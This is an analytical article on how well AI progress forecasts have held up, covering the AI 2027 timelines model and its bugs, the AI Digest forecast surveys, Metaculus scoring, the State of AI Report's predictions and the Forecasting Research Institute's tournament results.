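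The AI Futures Project says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a major individual donor, whom it doesn't name. An earlier version of its website mentioned only charitable donations and grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the project from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $500,000 of it depending on donations from others. It also lists $548,000 for METR, so one donor was funding both the forecast and the measurements behind it.

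Early dates suit a donor who fears an AI catastrophe. The project's staff share that fear and now call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development. If the funding biases the forecasts, it probably does so through who is chosen to do the work, as company money did in the research on heart drugs.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company develops a *superhuman coder* in March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It has a superintelligence by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks.

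The AI 2027 authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030. Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' central estimate. The authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after AI 2027 was published.

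### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

AI 2027 supports its scenario's dates with two published models. Most of the criticism concerned the simpler one, which extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons.

The calculation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster then guesses how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years of human work, about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Another forecaster on the team chose a month and a half, about 10 doublings away.

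The next assumption is how quickly the doublings come, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the first. The authors gave a 45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 45% to ordinary exponential growth, and 10% to growth that slows down.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
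|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The two guesses about the required horizon lead to dates more than two years apart under exponential growth, but only eight months apart under accelerating growth. The shape of the growth curve therefore matters more than the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace of research. The program adds a few more for making the AI fast and cheap enough, then converts the total into calendar time by assuming that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. Lifland's central estimates were that AI had already made research about 1.1 times as fast, and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Later in the simulation, one calendar month can therefore produce several months of progress.

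The program repeats the calculation many times with different values from each forecaster's ranges, which gives a spread of dates. With Lifland's values, the median was August 2027. The second model, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds further hurdles, gave December 2028.

### Two critics and $1,000

Hundreds of people reviewed the text of AI 2027 before publication, by the authors' count, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Gary Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI over FrontierMath, received the full website but said he had read only a little of the draft. The timelines model still had a serious bug when it was published. Reviewers can give excellent comments on the story without reading the roughly 300 lines of code behind one of its appendices, so the number of reviewers is a poor guide to how well the model was checked.

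The authors also published the code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted a long critique, researched in their spare time. As one test, titotal ran the model backwards. A reasonable formula for AI's effect on research should give reasonable answers for the past, but this one implied that researchers in 2022 had worked at about 0.6 times the speed they would have managed without AI.

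The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway through the simulated progress, it used the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this only with the part above 1, which is the speed-up that AI adds:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

At that point, simulated AI assistance made research 206% faster, rather than the 87% Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

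Peter Johnson, another critic, found further problems, and the AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. The authors addressed both critics' points and made a few smaller improvements of their own, which moved Lifland's median for this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, as the scenario depicts, fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Other complaints were about differences between the write-up and the code. For the second model, the authors showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters chose themselves. The authors agreed that they should have explained this better. They also pointed out that the write-up did list those dates, and titotal withdrew a claim that it had left them out.

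On its website and on Twitter, the AI 2027 team showed METR's measurements beside a rising curve that didn't come from the timelines model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote the scenario, later compared the curve with results from new AI models. It was a simplified version that Lifland had meant to replace, but he ran out of time. The team later discovered that a bug had made it rise faster in 2025 than almost any of the model's simulations.

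They argue that the faulty chart understated their case, because new results would have looked better against a typical simulation. Later data support this. In February 2026 they found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation with the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the chart. Anyone judging AI 2027 by that chart, its most visible graph, would have concluded that progress was about a third slower than predicted.

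Both bugs made AI progress look faster, as a funder worried about AI might expect, but this is weak evidence of bias. Lifland was working to a deadline and hadn't tested the model against the past, which is enough to explain the first bug. Sceptics also did much of the searching for errors, and they had less reason to look for ones that made the dates too late.

### The argument over faster-than-exponential growth

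The authors acknowledged the coding errors but rejected titotal's main objection, that they had given too much weight to accelerating growth. They now think the 45% weight they gave it was too low.

Their main argument is the one Kwa described, that an AI that could do everything humans can would have an infinite time horizon. They also argue that very long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do 1,000-year tasks would already have most of what it needs for 2,000-year ones, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones may require a lot of specialised knowledge.

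titotal replied that many curves fit METR's data, as Moss's reanalysis also found, and that the particular curve in the model behaves strangely. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

T / (1 − d) months.

With the model's central values, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

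The AI Futures Project answered that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who starts the model at 15 nanoseconds should also give it much slower doublings at first. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the date still depends heavily on d, which nobody can measure.

Lifland tried to estimate d from his own programming experience, without looking at what his answers would imply for the forecast. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If d is constant, the formula produces an infinite horizon after 64 months at 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. Lifland calls these estimates rough intuitions. He used about 0.92 in the next model, for which the formula gives 56 months.

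The infinite-horizon argument does not show when the acceleration begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. The authors agree with titotal that the apparent acceleration in the data so far is weak evidence either way.

With public code, readers can determine whether a program does what its authors intended, whether its curves fit the past, and how much a disputed assumption matters. Lifland said that a reader who rules out this kind of acceleration but accepts the rest of the model would still get a probability above 10% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. But rerunning the code can't show which value of d is right or what horizon a superhuman coder needs. It also can't test the view of an AI safety researcher who, commenting on the authors' reply, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would require at least one more breakthrough,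 which would add a delay of very uncertain length.

titotal also thought it irresponsible to encourage people to plan their lives around such a model. The authors answered that these decisions depend on a forecast anyway. For example, someone who spends years at law school is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. This justifies making a forecast, but it doesn't justify making one look more solid than it is. The authors have since added a disclaimer that the model relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

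### The authors grade their own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo could start checking their AI 2027 scenario within a year because it contains dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts each measurable prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

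| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The first three rows are among the 15 quantitative predictions. The last row is a qualitative prediction, and the authors judged most of those to be on pace.

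The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. They explained this choice and published a spreadsheet that lets readers combine the results differently. Their preferred method also made their scenario look less accurate, so it is hard to argue that they chose it to make themselves look good.

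The choice considerably changes the forecast. In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. At 58% the transition would begin around April 2028, and at 84% around May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

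The authors also had to estimate some of the outcomes, because AI companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs and no public dataset records how much AI speeds up AI research. Of all the measures, this speedup mattered most to the scenario and was the hardest for outsiders to check. The authors put the outcome at only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted, mainly because they now thought AI had been less helpful in early 2025 than they had believed at the time.

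A few months earlier, in autumn 2025, an outsider's post titled *Checking in on AI-2027* had been more generous. It concluded that progress was about a month behind the scenario, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario was only about five months old in August, so a one-month delay means progress was at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. The post also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

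In a note added to their own grading by August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of data up to July. That pace would move the start of the transition to around August 2027.

### Three milestones in eleven months

In December 2025 the project replaced its original models with the AI Futures Model. It also replaced the superhuman coder milestone with a slightly different one, the *automated coder*, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later updates gave more attention to the *superhuman AI researcher*, a milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most demanding milestone is an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

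| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |
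| November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | Authors' range: 35–65% before 2028 |

The figures for the automated coder come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's forecasts from April 2025 and August 2026 give similar dates, but for different milestones (middle column). An AI that can replace researchers is a much harder target than one that can replace programmers, so a similar date for it implies faster progress.

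In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly but acknowledged that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. Fourteen months earlier, titotal had criticized the original model on both points. The update's authors added two other ways to set the model's target, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

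Less than three months later, they changed their dates sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's main result, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, was that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index of test scores since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. It put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

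Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. The arithmetic is simple:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February the authors had estimated that a related measure, the speed-up in software research, was far behind the scenario.

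Both inputs are uncertain. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be a speedup of just 8%, even with the 80% share. If the acceleration is 1.9 but AI accounts for only 40% of it, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.4 times. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 reports that the public version omits the evidence for this. The AI Futures Project therefore based its largest revision of the year on evidence that outsiders can't fully examine.

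The authors checked their conclusion with several other calculations. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while extending self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These methods use different mathematics, but most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what AI companies and their staff report, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

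### Scoring a forecast that keeps moving

The AI 2027 project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its staff spent much of 2025 lengthening their timelines, though a donor alarmed about AI might have preferred shorter ones. They also keep dated versions of their forecasts online, so readers can see what they believed at each point.

The old forecasts made the November revision more informative. Lifland and colleagues could report that in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A group that published only its latest opinion could have claimed that the same news confirmed what it had always thought.

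But a series of forecasts also gives forecasters several chances to look good. Suppose a forecaster gives the same event a 55% chance for one year, 30% for the next and 80% for the last. If the event happens, the Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.20, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.24. Someone who quotes only the last forecast can report 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, they can quote the second forecast instead, which scores 0.09. Scoring every forecast, weighted by how long it was in force, removes this advantage, provided the event stays the same. The project would make this much easier by continuing to report a probability for the original superhuman coder milestone alongside its newer ones.

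The newer milestones are also difficult to resolve. One depends on whether a company "would rather" dismiss its researchers than give up AI, a choice it may never face, and the best evidence will be inside the company. The November forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. That condition is sensible for a group calling for a slowdown, but if companies do slow down, people will argue about whether they slowed enough to excuse a missed forecast.

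Even a clear result for the original milestone would be weak evidence of the model's quality. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the version with the bug, which gave this about a 55% chance, will get a Brier score of 0.20. That is better than the 0.49 for the corrected version, which gave it about 30%. The code would still have been wrong, and someone had to read it to find the bug.

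## The 2025 AI Digest survey and other public scorecards

Lifland and his colleagues also helped run a survey in which 421 people recorded forecasts about AI in 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, opened the survey on 30 November 2024 and closed it on 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited mainly through Twitter and a newsletter. About a year later, Epoch AI published the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

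The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If people with such views exaggerate how fast AI is improving, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

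| Question (for the end of 2025) | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks, where 1 matches an expert's solution | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
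| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks. It was far too low on revenue, the figure in the table that an AI company or investor would have had the most reason to exaggerate. The respondents greatly overestimated only public concern.

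Some of the errors came from the information AI Digest supplied. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, acknowledged that they had given 35% as the best Cybench score without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting point would have given 72%, half as far from the outcome as the actual median forecast. The revenue figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The same expected growth from there would have given a median of about $22 billion, which is still much too low.

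The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines a group whose forecasts were much too low with a larger group whose forecasts were somewhat too high. OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey, and its reported score of 24% was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overreacted, and their median was around 10% too high.

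### One good year and a forecast for 2030

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI around 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on course for 2030. The qualifier matters because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ largely over how well high benchmark scores predict an AI's ability to do useful work.

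The survey results fit this explanation. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One year of benchmark forecasts therefore gives little reason to trust either group's long-range dates.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it. That is very good overall, but the results varied widely by question, with 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. The hundreds of ranges are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because there were only seven outcomes, and a surprisingly good year for AI would push most of them in the same direction.

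### Who settled the outcomes

Survey respondents committed to their answers in advance, but AI companies supplied or influenced many of the facts used to judge those answers. This made the scoring less independent of the companies.

Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Risk | Rise in rating | Median probability | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
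| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind these ratings and stopped rating persuasion, so that question could not be resolved. OpenAI presumably didn't have the survey in mind, but it had a stake in the ratings because a model rated "high" under the original framework was supposed to have extra safeguards before release. Some respondents had allowed for a reluctance to report high risks, so they were partly forecasting what OpenAI would be willing to report.

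The organisers also had to decide how to resolve the weapons question, because the new framework covered only biological and chemical risks and measured them differently. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question void, but the final ruling was Yes. With that ruling, the median forecasts on the three resolved risk questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If the question had been voided, the average would be 0.14, which is good. The ruling may well be correct, but it determined whether the respondents' risk forecasts scored well or poorly.

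Companies also helped produce some of the benchmark results. Ajeya Cotra explains in her Planned Obsolescence post about her forecasts that the Cybench outcome came from Anthropic's test of its own model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic used only 39 of the 40 tasks, but this hardly matters because the score with all 40 would have been between 80% and 82.5%. The RE-Bench result is more doubtful. The question specified seven tasks, but the published result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro covers five, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if tested.

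A forecasting question can be hard to settle even when nobody has an obvious interest in the answer, as happened with the OSWorld benchmark. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, pointed out that one Claude model had scored up to 28% on the old version and about 36% on the new one, while an OpenAI system had dropped from 36% to 31%. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, Lifland wrote that he would ask the developers for a score on the original tasks and, if he couldn't get one, make his best estimate or void the question.

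Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6%. Manifold traders were betting on ten-point bands, and the market resolved according to AI Digest's figure, so the correction moved the answer from the 60–70% band to the 70–80% band and changed which bets won.

Epoch ran the FrontierMath tests itself rather than relying on OpenAI's, but it used a version of the benchmark that later turned out to have faults in 43% of its main problems. If the best model got no credit on any of the faulty problems, its 40.7% would correspond to about 71% of the sound ones. That is an extreme case, since some of the faults may have been harmless. In Epoch AI's write-up, the author admits expecting a score clearly above 50% and thinking 75% was reasonable, and blames the miss on overreacting to o3 and misjudging which problems AI would find hard. The faulty problems may also have contributed.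 A forecaster with a more accurate view of AI's mathematical ability could therefore have scored worse than one who said 40%.

Because Lifland made the rulings and chose the scoring method, he kept his own name off the leaderboard, but three of his colleagues appear on it, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. These are good results, although they include only staff who agreed to be named. AI Digest published its reasons for each ruling, so sceptics can challenge each one. Someone with no colleagues in the contest would still have been a better choice for the role, and appointing such a person would have taken little effort.

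The wording of a question can matter as much as who resolves it. Cotra, who came third, predicted revenue of about $17 billion and was badly wrong. The question was about *annualised* revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by 12. The companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so the same forecast would have been one of the best in the survey if the question had been about that total.

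### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website that two physicists founded in 2015, has a much more developed system for recording and judging forecasts. It stores the exact time of every prediction and scores each one according to how long it stood. For a yes-or-no question, the basic score at any moment is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Like the Brier score, this rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely.

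Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, gives 40% on the second, 70% on the third, which stands through the fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The last forecast alone would have scored +68. Averaging daily scores also counts the earlier forecasts, so it would suit the AI 2027 authors, who change their forecasts often.

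If an event happens early, Metaculus scores the remaining days as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could cheat on a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 by predicting nearly 100% at first, because only a Yes can end the question early, and lowering the figure as the deadline approached. Metaculus also hides the crowd's median at the start of many tournament questions, so that people can't get a decent score by copying it.

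Anyone can propose a question on Metaculus, though many come from its staff. Volunteer moderators elected by users review the proposals, but only the site's administrators can resolve questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to name an authoritative source and plan for its disappearance, which would have helped with the persuasion question. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This keeps rulings simple, but it favours questions with an easily available number over ones such as how much AI has improved medical care. If the facts remain unclear or events overturn one of a question's assumptions, administrators can void the question, and nobody gets a score.

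Metaculus's latest published record on AI questions alone seems to be a 2023 staff analysis. The crowd's median had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Critics had called the crowd's performance close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller selection. The Metaculus staff replied that even a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time on these questions. This is a fair defence against the charge of guessing, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show that the crowd's probabilities were accurate.

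The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by treating each one as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores. The median forecast scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

A reader pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data. The staff directed the reader to Metaculus's public data interface and offered to share the code, which they called "a bit of a mess". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used that interface to download 568 resolved yes-or-no questions on all topics and calculated a Brier score of 0.084 for the crowd. That score doesn't show that Metaculus has become better at forecasting AI, because Spiro used different questions and kept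 only those with at least 20 forecasters. AI questions may also be harder than most.

Metaculus's best-known AI forecast, which predicts when general AI will arrive, has not been scored yet. Its median moved from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the question requires less than many definitions of general AI do, so a reader who quotes the date without the resolution rules may be describing a different event.

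Funders can also commission questions on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for a set of AI forecasts in 2019 and published its own review of their accuracy in 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyses only the Metaculus forecasts but discloses that the same questions also ran on another platform, Hypermind. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy was hiding a worse result, and readers at least know that the other forecasts exist.

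### An investor's hit rate

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Its author is Nathan Benaich, a general partner at the investment firm Air Street Capital, according to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*. He has invested in AI companies since 2013, so he has a financial interest in how people see the industry.

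Benaich and his team grade their own predictions and publish the original wording with a reason for each verdict. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if partly right predictions earn nothing, 57% if they earn half a point and 67% if they earn a full point. How partly right predictions are scored matters more than it used to, because the team judged 5 of its 10 predictions from 2025 partly right, compared with 8 of the previous 59.

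Because the verdicts are public, readers can look for generous ones. The State of AI Report team says its predictions have deadlines about a year away, and it has marked itself wrong for being early. For example, it counts as a miss its 2018 prediction that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war, although this later came true. But its scorecard also lists a hit for a 2020 prediction that Nvidia would not end up buying the chip designer Arm. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, more than a year after the prediction. The verdict is defensible because the deal was still incomplete when the year ended, but someone with no stake in the score might have been stricter.

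The bigger problem is that the predictions have no probabilities. A forecaster who gets five out of ten predictions right has a hit rate of 50%, which is very good if everyone else gave each event a 20% chance and very poor if they gave each one an 80% chance.

Benaich's team argues that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. That is plausible for predictions such as the collapse of a particular takeover, but readers can't check it without knowing how likely the events seemed at the time. Stated probabilities would help, but forecasters can also get good Brier scores by answering easy questions, so readers need other people's forecasts on the same questions too. In the example, if the first forecaster had said 60% each time, their Brier score would be 0.26, better than the 0.34 for everyone who said 20%.

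Metaculus makes this kind of comparison with its Peer score, which measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than everyone else on the same question. The State of AI Report now invites readers to vote on its open predictions. If the team saved those votes before the outcomes were known and published them with the verdicts, readers could judge roughly how surprising each correct prediction was.

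### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. They don't appear to have published any interim results. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog asked for first-quarter figures so that respondents could see how they were doing.

Cotra has published her own forecasts for 2026, including a median of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue and an 80% chance that it would exceed $60 billion. She also predicted which practical tasks AI would be able to do, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. For instance, she expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, but not a wedding with 100 guests. Where a direct test would be too difficult, she plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know the technology well. Their judgements may be fair, but a reader who distrusts her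 cannot reproduce them.

The survey includes a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizons at the end of 2026. METR changed its tasks in November, which makes the question harder to resolve. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers will use a new set of tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. Since many of the new tasks have no human timings, the organisers will have to judge whether the new set meets that condition.

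## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and benchmark

AI Digest's survey tested forecasts for a single year, but many funders care more about the next few decades and can't wait that long to learn which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for evidence that skill at short-range forecasting predicts accuracy over the long range. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first *superforecasters*, people selected for their strong tournament records.

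Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has awarded the institute more than $17 million, including $10.1 million in February 2025. Its grant page *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists an earlier $6.3 million. *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts, and *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* lists $100,000 for a test of how well AI systems forecast. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch AI's main donor. High estimates of AI risk would make Coefficient Giving's spending on reducing that risk look wiser.

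### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines from a couple of years away to 2100. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

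After four months of debate, the tournament's experts and superforecasters still largely disagreed about AI. Longterm Wiki gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 3%, almost eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

The tournament's subject matched its funder's interests, but the superforecasters gave low estimates, which would have disappointed a funder hoping for alarming numbers. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its write-up, so the low estimates don't seem to have damaged the funder's goodwill.

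### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts and gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that came true.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
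| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a probability between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The results weren't independent. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than either group expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence for them.

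The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

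Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute points out that the 38 questions suited such rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

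### Short-run skill and long-run risk

For funders, the tournament's most important result is that the most accurate forecasters did not mostly give low estimates of AI risk, so their accuracy is not a reason to believe low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy gives limited evidence, so far, about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

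There could still be a weak link. Thirty-eight outcomes measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak but real correlation would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Even a clear correlation would not have shown that the accurate forecasters were right about 2100. Forecasting next year's test scores mostly requires knowing the current trend and how often trends break. But no past trend measures whether people will be able to control machines that don't exist yet, and estimating the chance of extinction requires a view on that.

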